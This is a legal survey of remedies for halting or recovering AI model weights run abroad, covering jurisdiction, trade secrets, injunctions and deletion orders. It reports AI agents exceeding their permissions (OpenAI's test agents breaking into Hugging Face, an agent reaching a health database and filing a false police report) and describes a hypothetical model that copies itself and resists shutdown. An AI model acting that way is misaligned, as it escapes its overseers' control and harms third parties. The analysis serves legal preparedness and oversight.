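# Legal remedies for recovering control of an AI model hosted across borders

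## What has to be stopped, and where a state's power ends

Recovering control of an AI model hosted across borders means using the law to halt, secure or get back a model that runs on servers in another country without the consent of its developer or of a government it affects. Most of the tools come from older law on property, trade secrets, computer crime, court procedure and export control, and from the obligations states owe one another. Little of this law was written with AI models in mind. Recovery is difficult because a model is a file that anyone holding it can copy in minutes, and because a state's police and court officers can generally act only inside its own borders.

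### The file and its copies

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, a process called inference. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic), while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. A thief who gets the weights therefore gets most of what the developer paid for, and can use it on rented machines.

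Many copies of a model usually exist before anything goes wrong. Barnett points out that developers train a frontier model by running many instances on separate hardware, and save snapshots of the weights along the way. A company that sells access to the model then puts more copies in the data centres that serve its customers.

How quickly could another copy leave? Take a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and allow one byte for each. The file comes to 10^12 bytes, about one terabyte, which is also the size that Barnett gives for the top open models, the ones whose developers publish the weights. A byte is eight bits, and a 10-gigabit link carries 10^10 bits per second, so:

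8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Real transfers run somewhat slower, and a developer that caps outgoing traffic can slow a thief much more. On a 1-gigabit connection, the same file takes a little over two hours. That is still very fast compared with a court, where even an urgent application takes time to draft, file and hear. If every holder passes the file to one new holder at the 10-gigabit rate, one copy becomes sixteen after four rounds, or about 53 minutes.

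This is why the comparison with stolen goods is limited. A thief loses a painting when the police recover it, but a thief who loses one copy of the weights may have others, and nobody can easily check. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, because a developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival state. Barnett sets this demanding standard with catastrophically dangerous models in mind. In an ordinary commercial dispute, a court would probably accept weaker proof, such as a sworn statement and a forensic search of the defendant's machines, but that may not be enough for a dangerous model.

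### Who stands behind a running model

Several separate companies usually stand between a model's weights and the people who use the model or are harmed by it. The operator is the person or organisation that decides to run the model and gives it its tasks. Most operators rent their machines from a host, typically a cloud company. The host may own its data centre or rent space from another firm, which manages the power, cooling and physical security. Network companies carry the traffic in and out. If users reach the model through a domain name, the operator registered that name through another company, called a registrar. The developer who trained the model may be the operator or may have no part in the chain.

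These parties can do very different things. An operator can shut the model down and delete the weights. A host can switch off the machines, lock the customer's account, preserve a copy of the disk for investigators and look up who has been paying. A data-centre company can cut the power, but it may not know which rack holds the model, and it risks taking other customers offline. Network companies can block traffic, but the model keeps running. A registrar can disable the domain name, which stops people who rely on the name from reaching the server but leaves the server running. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous systems that are already running, Perez (2026) sees this as the core of the problem with AI agents, because many actors share control and a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another.

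The companies in the chain often belong to different countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56%. Companies from the country where the data centre stood accounted for only 11% of total investment. The numbers are rough, since they include planned projects and investment stands in for computing power, and the paper calls the result an initial estimate. Still, they suggest that a server abroad quite often belongs to a company that the US government can give orders to.

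For 53% of the projects in the same data, representing 36% of the investment, Richardson and colleagues could not identify from public sources who ran the facility. Someone trying to stop a model there might not know whom to contact.

### Four aims

"Recovering control" of a model can mean halting inference, preventing further copies, getting the weights returned or deleted, or finding out who holds them. A measure that serves one of these aims may do nothing for another, or may undermine it.

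If a model is attacking hospital computers, the first step is to halt inference. This requires reaching someone who can switch off the machine, but not identifying the operator. The weights remain on the disk, however, and the operator can start again somewhere else. Switching off the machine may also wipe its working memory and alert the operator, which makes it harder to find out who holds other copies. An investigator might therefore prefer to leave the server running for a day and watch where it connects, while the hospitals would presumably want it shut off immediately.

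The 13 minutes calculated above matter most for preventing further copies. This requires a freeze, in which the host isolates the server from the network and locks the account before the customer knows. A freeze is only useful while few people have the file. Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to stop the spread of weights shared within a limited group, though they could hardly verify that they had succeeded. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model small enough to run on unmonitored machines, Barnett considers preventing its use effectively impossible.

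"Return" doesn't quite fit a file, because the developer nearly always has its own copy. The developer wants nobody else to have one, so in practice the claim is for deletion. Wiping the host's disk too early may destroy the only evidence of who else received the weights, so a careful order would have the host preserve a sealed copy first.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also treats restricting inference, limiting the spread of models and tracking chips as separate tasks that need different tools. For one class of incident in which an AI system resists its controllers, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes that responders shut down or segment networks, deny the system computing infrastructure and coordinate internationally. These steps are meant to halt and contain the system, and none of them would recover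 the weights.

### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Each of the four aims needs a state with the authority to order it and a state, which may be a different one, whose officials can carry out the order. Lawyers call a state's authority its jurisdiction and commonly divide it into three kinds. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021), a commentary on an influential American summary of the law, defines jurisdiction to prescribe as the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate as the authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts, and jurisdiction to enforce as the authority to compel people to comply. Some scholars use only two kinds. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) includes adjudication in the other two. The threefold division is more useful for hosted models because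 a developer can easily win before a judge who cannot make anyone obey.

The leading case on the limits of a state's power arose from a collision on the high seas on 2 August 1926, when the French mail steamer Lotus struck the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt and eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

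The Court's 1927 judgment restricted enforcement abroad. Unless custom or a treaty permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". But the judgment left states wide discretion to make rules and hear cases at home about persons, property and acts abroad. Writers who speak of the Lotus principle often mean this discretion. Turkey won the case after prosecuting a foreigner for what he did on a foreign ship, but its police had arrested him in a Turkish port.

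According to van Benthem and colleagues, a group of European and Chinese lawyers, states today accept that a government needs some link to foreign conduct in order to regulate it. The link may be territory, the nationality of the actor or the victim, or a threat to the state's vital interests. Any state may regulate a few crimes, such as genocide, without such a link. Whether international law also limits which foreign disputes a court may hear is less clear. The American summary recognizes no such limit in customary international law, while Ryngaert argues that custom at least potentially contains one. Neither side disputes that one state's officials may act on another's soil only with that state's consent or under some specific authority in international law.

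A state can usually find a link to a hosted model more easily than it can send someone to the server. The state where the server stands, the home states of the company that runs it and of the model's developer, and the state where the model does harm can probably all point to a link. No customary rule ranks such claims against each other, as van Benthem and colleagues note. Sending someone is harder still if nobody knows where the server is, because then nobody knows which state to ask for consent.

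Governments have partly got round this by ordering companies within their own territory to act on data that those companies control elsewhere. Van Benthem and colleagues leave open whether such an order amounts to enforcement abroad, and think it may be too early to say that customary international law is changing.

The state where the server stands can also refuse to give a foreign order any effect. Byrne, in *The Law of the Webserver is the Law of the Website*, goes further and argues that the law of the server's location governs whatever it hosts. Byrne is an advocate on this question, as counsel for the website 4chan against the British regulator Ofcom, and the American ruling that the essay relies on is narrower than Byrne's claim. In *Trump Media v. De Moraes*, a federal court found in 2025 that two companies did not have to obey a Brazilian judge's directives, because nobody had properly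 served the directives, under the relevant treaties or otherwise, or taken the established steps to give them effect in the United States. A foreign claimant who follows the procedure would be in a different position but might still lose. Byrne's claim is also weaker for a company with staff and money in the country that gives the order. Byrne more or less concedes this, and explains the large technology companies' obedience to European rules by their European establishments.

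### Orders against persons and orders against things

The American Society of International Law (ASIL) describes the power to adjudicate as a country's ability to subject "persons or things" to the process of its courts. The distinction between persons and things matters in practice. An order against a person requires them to do something or stop doing it. The standard example is an injunction, in which the court orders the operator to shut the model down and can punish the operator for contempt if the model keeps running. For such an order, the server's location matters less than the location of the operator or the operator's money.

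An order against a thing applies to an object such as a server, a disk or a domain name. Officials carry it out by taking control of the object, which they can do without knowing who owns it. But they, or officials of a state willing to help, must be able to reach it.

Model weights do not fit neatly into the division between orders against things and orders against people. A court can have a disk seized, but the same file may be on many other disks that the seizure does not affect. An order against a person can cover every copy that person controls, in any country, as long as the person obeys. Because a cloud company is a legal person, a court can order it to switch off a machine that the court's own officers could not reach.

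### Three cases

How well the legal tools work depends heavily on the facts, and three cases cover most of the range.

In Case A, a developer serves its own model from a cloud company's data centre abroad, and a government wants the service stopped. That government may be the developer's own, that of the country hosting the data centre, or that of a third country whose people the model has harmed. The model has not been stolen, and the developer and the cloud company are both identifiable and have a lot to lose. An order to the developer alone may be enough, as when Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a US government order in June 2026. If the cloud company is American, as the investment figures above suggest it often will be, the United States can also direct an order to that company. The likely problem in Case A is that too many states will have a claim and their orders will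 conflict.

In Case B, someone has stolen a developer's weights and runs them on a rented server in a state whose courts and police are willing to help. The developer knows the host, but the operator is identified only by a customer account, quite possibly in a false name. Local officials can seize the server, but the thief may copy the weights again before they do, and the host's records may not lead to a real person.

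In Case C, copies of a model run on hosts in several states that do not cooperate, and nobody can identify an operator. The operator may be well hidden, or there may be none because the model itself obtains computing power and copies its weights to new servers. A court then has nobody to name in an injunction, and the only officials who could lawfully seize the machines belong to states that will not send them.

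"Loss of control", meaning that a model acts outside the direction of both its developer and its operator, does not describe Case B, where the thief may fully control the model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that control is relative, so one party can have it while another has lost it. Case C is a loss of control in the full sense only if no hidden operator is directing the model.

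Case C is hypothetical. Barnett writes that future models may be able to acquire computing resources, copy themselves and adapt to shutdown attempts, and that some of these might spread widely without being especially dangerous. The nearest recorded event is the July 2026 intrusion into the model repository Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. It falls well short of Case C because, as Perez recounts, OpenAI traced the agents to itself within four days.

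## What legal claim anyone has to a model

To get a court to order someone to stop running a model, a claimant needs a cause of action, meaning a set of facts for which the law grants a remedy. It is not enough that the model is dangerous or that the claimant built it. In Case B, where a thief runs stolen weights on a rented server, the developer has several causes of action. In Cases A and C there may be no theft, and the claimant then has to rely on the harm the model does.

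### Trade secrets

Trade secret law fits stolen weights best. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must show that the information has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily work it out, that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means such as theft or a breach of confidence. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive sets nearly the same test.

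Weights that a developer keeps on controlled servers should meet trade secret law's requirement of reasonable precautions. Selling access to the model doesn't disclose the weights, since customers see only its outputs. The law doesn't require perfect security, so a successful theft doesn't prove that the precautions were unreasonable. A developer that let every employee download the weights without a confidentiality agreement would have a harder time showing that it took reasonable precautions.

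The model's owner can sue for trade secret theft, and so can a licensee who holds rights in the secret. The US attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction against the theft. A hospital that the model attacks has no claim of this kind, and neither does a foreign government, because they hold no rights in the secret.

A cloud company that rents a machine to a thief probably knows nothing about the weights on it, so it does not meet the knowledge requirement for misappropriation. A detailed letter from the developer would give the company reason to know that the weights are stolen, but it could still argue that storing a customer's file is not "using" the secret.

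A trade secret claim weakens quickly if the weights spread. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeal court overturned an injunction against a man who had posted a DVD-decryption program online, because the association had not shown that the code was still secret when he posted it. The original thief remains liable for damages, but after a public leak, trade secrecy is a difficult basis for an order against someone who downloads the weights after thousands of others have.

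### Copyright and licences

It is doubtful that copyright covers model weights. If it does, it would help where trade secret law does not, because it survives publication and an owner can enforce it against anyone who makes a copy, regardless of what that person knew.

American copyright law defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses to bring about a certain result. Weights arguably fit that definition. But copyright also requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and no human chose the numbers in a weights file. Copyright does protect compiled software, which a machine also produces, but a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, and weights are not a translation of any text. A developer's best argument is probably that its engineers' creative choices about data and training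 show up in the result, somewhat as a photographer's choices show up in a photograph.

No court appears to have settled whether copyright protects model weights. Meta sent copyright takedown notices after its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, but a company can send such a notice without a court ruling that the copyright exists.

Other countries offer a little more protection. The UK's 1988 copyright statute treats the person who arranged for a computer-generated work to be made as its author, though the government has consulted on repealing this rule. The EU protects databases that took substantial investment, but its top court held in 2004 that money spent creating the data does not count, and training a model is arguably a way of creating data. A claimant may have a stronger claim to the files around the weights. Human engineers wrote much of the code that trains and runs the model, so a thief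 who also took that code has infringed copyright in the ordinary way.

Breach of contract is simpler to prove. The claimant must show an agreement, a breach of its terms and a resulting loss. Meta's licence for its later Llama models, for example, lets Meta terminate the licence if the user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets the file from a friend may have agreed to nothing. With ordinary software, the owner could claim copyright infringement instead, since an American appeal court ruled in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that a user who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. A model's owner cannot make that claim over the weights if copyright does not protect them.

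### Computer misuse

Hacking laws punish unauthorised access to computers. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional access without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. It lets the victim sue for compensation and an injunction, most often by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates criminal offences but no civil claim, so under that Act the developer depends on the police and prosecutors.

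The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies well to an outsider who broke into the developer's network, but it may not apply to an employee who copied weights they could access for their job. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court cleared a police officer of violating the Act after he searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money, because he was entitled to use the database. The Act is also of little use against someone who later obtained the model without accessing the developer's computers.

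The advantage of computer misuse law is that a claimant doesn't have to own the model. A hospital can sue or complain to prosecutors as the owner of the computers under attack, even if nobody stole the weights. Perez notes that President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. A claimant still has to show that a person acted intentionally. This is straightforward when a thief uses a model to attack a hospital, but very difficult in Case C, where there may be nobody whose intention a court could examine.

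### Property in a file

A property claim would help the developer because it can be enforced even against someone who did nothing wrong, which would avoid arguments about what a host knew. But English law long recognised two kinds of personal property, things one can physically possess and rights one can enforce by suing, such as debts, and a weights file is neither. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a company could not keep a customer's database as security for an unpaid bill, because nobody can possess a database in the legal sense.

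Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law in the UK that December, a thing, including a digital thing, no longer has to fit one of the old categories of property to attract property rights. The Act leaves the courts to decide what qualifies. The Law Commission, the official body whose work led to the Act, had mainly crypto-tokens in mind, and gave weight to whether one person's use of a thing prevents another's. Two people can't both spend the same bitcoin, but they can run copies of the same model at the same time.

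So the Act probably does not make weights property, though nothing in it rules this out. New Zealand's highest court took a broader view in *Dixon v R* (2015), a case about a security worker who copied a bar's CCTV footage. It held that digital files were property under the criminal law. In the United States, some courts have allowed claims for taking electronic records or domain names, but many states' trade secret statutes displace such claims when they rest on the same facts as a trade secret claim. Even a court that treated files as property would have to decide whether the thief's copy is the developer's property or a new item.

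### Delivery up, destruction and deletion

A claimant who wins at trial can usually get damages and a permanent order against further use. For weights, an order that the defendant hand over the material (delivery up) or destroy it is more valuable. The EU directive expressly allows a court to order either for an electronic file that contains a trade secret. American judges can order a defendant to take positive steps to protect the secret, a power broad enough to include deletion.

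A thief will often have changed the model by the time of trial, for instance by training it on other data. The EU directive extends remedies to goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, which should include a model built from stolen weights. If deletion would cause an innocent buyer disproportionate harm, however, the court may award money instead, a remedy much better suited to a commercial dispute than to a case about a dangerous model.

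Orders to delete models already exist in consumer law. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that the agency accused of misleading users about facial recognition. The company had to delete the users' data and the models and algorithms it developed with that data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, agreed to delete its images and anything built from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Both orders were settlements, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed deletion on a company that contested it.

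Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* (2026), a law firm's memo, treats destruction of the whole model as the most severe remedy available. Private claimants have also asked for it, including the New York Times in its copyright suit against OpenAI. A milder remedy is machine unlearning, which tries to reduce the influence of particular data while keeping the model. Quinn Emanuel warns that traces of the removed data often remain detectable, and that a poorly executed removal may help someone infer what the data was. Unlearning does not address the theft of an entire model file.

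All these orders share the problem Barnett described, that deletion is hard to verify. A sworn statement is some evidence of deletion when it comes from a company like Rite Aid, which had stores, executives and a great deal to lose if it lied, but very little when it comes from a thief who has a false name and a backup disk.

### Proving that a foreign model is a copy

If the developer can examine the suspect file, proof may be easy. Identical files have the same hash, a short string of characters calculated from their contents. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so a thief can defeat this test in seconds. But further training usually changes the weights only a little, and a statistical comparison can still reveal that the two models are related. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI used such a comparison to allege that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model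 from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, reporting a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied the allegation. The group could make the comparison only because both companies had published their weights.

A suspect model behind a foreign company's interface is harder, since the developer sees only its answers. One precaution is to train a model in advance to give odd replies to secret prompts. Suppose there are 20 such prompts, and an unrelated model would give the odd reply to each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the matches are independent, the chance of exactly five is at most:

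C(20,5) × (1/1,000)^5 = 15,504 × 10^-15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^-11, or about 1 in 64 billion.

Five matches would be strong evidence of copying if the prompts stayed secret and the developer can show it planted them before the theft.

The theft of methods is harder to prove. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes how claimants in older software cases proved use without seeing inside the defendant's product. Autodesk pointed to unusual bugs that a rival's program shared with its own. WeRide, a self-driving car company, won an early injunction in 2019 partly because a competitor had shown advanced driving ten weeks after a WeRide employee left, which WeRide's expert thought impossible without the stolen code. As the law firm concedes, the comparison is less convincing for AI because every large company releases new capabilities all the time.

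xAI's case against OpenAI failed before anyone got that far. Eight xAI employees allegedly left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. According to xAI, an engineer named Xuechen Li uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, copied code and internal documents to a personal device. Several of the departing employees had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. xAI asked the court to infer that OpenAI was behind the thefts or had benefited from them.

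Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Beck Reed Riden, the complaint described what the employees had done before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI had done. It did not allege that OpenAI had received the files or built them into its systems. California courts also refuse to assume that an employee will inevitably use an old employer's secrets in a new job. xAI's case was further hurt by an emergency order it had obtained earlier, which barred Li from working at OpenAI. OpenAI withdrew his job offer, so he never had a chance to use anything there.

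Judge Lin dismissed xAI's second attempt on 15 June 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had still not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take the secrets. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had also failed to allege plausibly that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the confidential information, and that the judge did not allow another amendment this time. The case therefore ended in the trial court without a ruling on how to trace a secret inside a model.

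A developer in Case B is in a better position than xAI was, because the stolen file is running on the server. The developer must still connect the file to a defendant who knew where it came from. A developer whose engineer has taken training methods to a foreign competitor, in his head or on a disk, faces much the same gap as xAI and is less likely to be able to compel the competitor to open its records.

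### Distillation

Distillation means sending a developer's model a large number of questions, collecting the answers and training a new model to imitate them. No file leaves the developer's servers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

Almost every claim is weaker against someone who trained a model on the developer's model's answers than against someone who stole the weights. The developer sold those answers to its customers, so they are hardly secret, and the American trade secret statute expressly treats reverse engineering as lawful. Machine-written answers may have no human author and therefore no copyright, and developers' terms often give customers whatever rights exist. An account holder also had permission to use the developer's computers, although that permission is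 easier to challenge if the account holder used a false identity.

The developer can argue that large-scale distillation is an improper way to acquire trade secrets. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an American appeal court held that mass scraping of an insurance-quote database could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. By analogy, 16 million exchanges obtained through fake accounts might reveal something that no ordinary customer could learn. Most developers also forbid distillation in their terms of service, so they can sue the account holder for breach of contract if they can find out who it is. But an American court may hold that federal copyright law displaces a contract claim that amounts to a ban on copying, as happened when the lyrics website Genius sued Google.

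Proof is difficult too. A suspect model that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT may have learned to do so from chatbot conversations posted online. The developer's account logs are better evidence, especially if they show systematic questioning from connected accounts shortly before the suspect model appeared.

### A model nobody stole

A developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence has given up secrecy, allowed copying, and usually kept no contractual way to recall the weights. In Case A, the developer may also have no objection to how its model runs. Anyone else who wants the model stopped needs a claim based on harm to the public.

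Public nuisance is the broadest possible claim. It traditionally covers unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety, and was classically used against blocked roads and foul smells. A government can normally sue without owning anything, while a private person usually has to show a special injury. On 1 June 2026, the Florida Attorney General filed a complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defining a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health" and asking for an order to abate it. The alleged harms concern ChatGPT's conversations with users, including encouragement of self-harm and violence.

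American courts disagree about whether nuisance law applies to products. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, partly because the manufacturer no longer controlled the pills after selling them. A California appeal court upheld liability in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier. The case for nuisance liability is stronger than in either of these when a model is served from the developer's own account, because the developer can still switch it off. The Oklahoma court's objection applies fully to openly released weights, and an order against the developer would not stop others from running their copies.

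Florida also relies on its consumer-protection statute, which forbids unfair, deceptive and unconscionable practices in trade or commerce. The state can obtain injunctions and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation without proving theft or a property right in the model. Trade or commerce includes providing a service to the public "by sale, rental, or otherwise", so the statute probably covers a free chatbot but not a criminal who runs a model privately to attack hospitals.

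Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked the Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Florida now cites intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including the Hugging Face breach, as evidence. It also argues that OpenAI should have little reason to oppose these limits because its leaders have publicly endorsed them.

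That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Reuters that the company paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. If so, OpenAI paused before any judge had ordered it to. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October.

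On 12 November four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) rests on a California statute that lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. The plaintiffs allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and cite an agent's access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny lists five practices the groups call unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control.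 The groups also call the conduct a public nuisance.

The plaintiffs first have to show that they may sue. A private party can use the California statute only if it has lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's highest court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a threat, which probably helps the groups. The plaintiffs must then persuade a judge that developing a powerful model is itself unlawful, which is much harder than showing that a particular intrusion was unlawful. There was no reported ruling as of 13 November.

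The nonprofits' suit mainly targets new models. Florida's mainly concerns ChatGPT as OpenAI already offers it, and the state asked for a halt to new models only in its September motion. Neither suit would recover a copy already running elsewhere, and both depend on the defendants having offices, money and reputations in the United States. The same legal theories could still support a narrower request, such as an order that an identified operator switch off a model that keeps breaking into hospital computer systems. A judge could grant that without deciding whether frontier AI development as a whole is lawful, and the state bringing the case would not need a special AI statute. The state may have to rely on these theories anyway, because American state AI laws, as Perez reads them, require companies to report, assess or disclose but give no one the power to halt a running system.

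## Injunctions that claim to bind people abroad

Even a claimant with a strong case may wait years for a trial. The usual remedy is an interim injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. Courts in many countries will grant one against a person abroad. Whether that person obeys depends mostly on what they stand to lose in the country whose court made the order.

### Getting an urgent order

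The fastest American version is the temporary restraining order. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026), lets a judge issue one without notice to the opponent. The applicant must swear to specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable harm will happen before the opponent can respond, and the applicant's lawyer must explain in writing why the court should act without notice. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for the same period. After that the applicant needs a preliminary injunction, which can last until trial but requires notice to the opponent.

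In Case B, the developer can easily explain why it is applying without notice, since a thief who hears about the application can copy the file in minutes. The sworn evidence would cover how the developer discovered the theft, the network logs, the server's address and whatever links the file there to the original. A well-prepared developer could probably file within a day or two, and a judge can rule the same day.

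Any applicant other than the US government must also give security to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. English courts ask for a promise to pay such losses and may require money to back it. Either requirement could be a problem for a small hospital that wants to shut down a large company's service.

The American test comes from a dispute over naval sonar, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (Roberts, 2008). The applicant must show that it is likely to win at trial, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. Lower courts had restricted the Navy's training off California because sonar might injure whales and other marine mammals. Chief Justice Roberts held that a possibility of harm was not enough. The Court found that the need to train sailors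 outweighed the risk to the animals and lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged, without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law.

A developer who can point to a thief's server should be able to show easily that harm is likely, but someone who fears that a model might one day escape or help build a weapon will find this much harder. State courts use their own, broadly similar tests, so Florida and the nonprofit groups suing the AI companies may face the same difficulty. *Winter* also suggests that a model in military use would be very hard to stop by injunction, because the Court told judges to defer to officers' professional judgment about military needs.

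English judges follow *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), whose principles Hill (2025) sets out in *Commercial Injunction*. The claimant need only show that there is a serious question to be tried, which is a lower bar than likely success. The judge then considers whether damages could later compensate the claimant if the court refuses the order, and the defendant if the court grants it. If either is in doubt, the judge looks for the course least likely to cause irreparable harm. The test favours the developer, because a thief with a false name will never pay damages, while a large developer can easily compensate a defendant it has wrongly stopped.

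An order to delete the weights is harder to get before trial than an order to stop running them. Hill quotes the High Court as ruling in 2025 that orders requiring positive action follow the same principles as other injunctions but usually carry a greater risk of injustice. Deletion may also be irreversible, so a judge would probably prefer to freeze the file until trial.

### Jurisdiction, foreign conduct and service

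A court also needs power over the particular defendant, which American lawyers call personal jurisdiction. The defendant must have formed some connection with the place where the court sits, and the Supreme Court held in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that harm to an American company is not enough by itself. Breaking into a developer's server in Virginia probably creates such a connection there. In England, a claimant usually needs permission to serve a defendant abroad, and must show a serious case that fits a listed category and that England is the proper place to hear it.

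A court can have power over a defendant without its own law covering what the defendant did abroad. For trade secrets, the leading American case is *Motorola Sols., Inc. v. Hytera Commc'ns Corp* (Hamilton, 2024). Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, hired three engineers from Motorola in Malaysia, who took thousands of confidential files. Hytera then used the stolen code in radios it sold around the world. Motorola sued in Chicago in March 2017, and in February 2020 a jury awarded it $764.6 million, which the trial judge later cut to $543.7 million.

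On 2 July 2024 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld $407.4 million of that award under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2024) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to apply the statute to conduct abroad. The Act can reach all worldwide sales resulting from a theft if someone committed "an act in furtherance" of the misappropriation in the United States. Hytera met this condition by marketing its radios at American trade shows.

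Motorola's copyright claim had less reach abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality* explains that Motorola could not recover for foreign sales because it had not proved an initial infringement inside the United States. In *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2024), scholars criticize the trade secret ruling because the court applied the foreign reach of a criminal statute to a civil claim, which they find hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's caution about applying American law abroad. If other courts follow the Seventh Circuit, though, Case B is easier than Motorola's whenever the thief copied the weights from an American server. A foreign buyer who received the file later and never dealt with the United States would be harder to reach.

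The claimant then has to serve the papers on the defendant, normally through a government office in the defendant's country under the Hague Service Convention of 1965. This can take months, but the Convention lets judges make urgent protective orders in the meantime. The Convention does not apply if the defendant's address is unknown. American judges sometimes allow service by email, but they disagree about whether the Convention permits this for defendants in China. An American injunction binds a party who has actual notice of it, regardless of how they learned of it. Still, a claimant who skips the treaty route gives a foreign court an easy reason to ignore the order, as happened to the Brazilian judge in the *Trump Media* case.

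### Defendants whose names nobody knows

In Case B the developer may know only an account number. English courts allow claims against "persons unknown" if the claimant can describe the defendants clearly and has a way to notify them of the case. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria* (2019), the UK Supreme Court contrasted squatters, whom a claimant can find at the property without knowing their names, with a hit-and-run driver whom nobody can find. An anonymous customer is closer to the squatters if the developer has a working email address for them.

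The most useful precedent for a copied file is *AMP v Persons Unknown* (2011). Someone had taken intimate pictures from a woman's missing phone and put them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it on. The High Court ordered everyone who held the files, identified or not, to stop distributing them. As Perez notes, such an order cannot undo earlier disclosures, and copies may spread faster than a claimant can obtain and enforce the order. In 2023, in a case about unauthorised Traveller camps, the UK Supreme Court accepted that an injunction can bind people who have not yet done anything wrong, but only if the claimant shows a compelling need.

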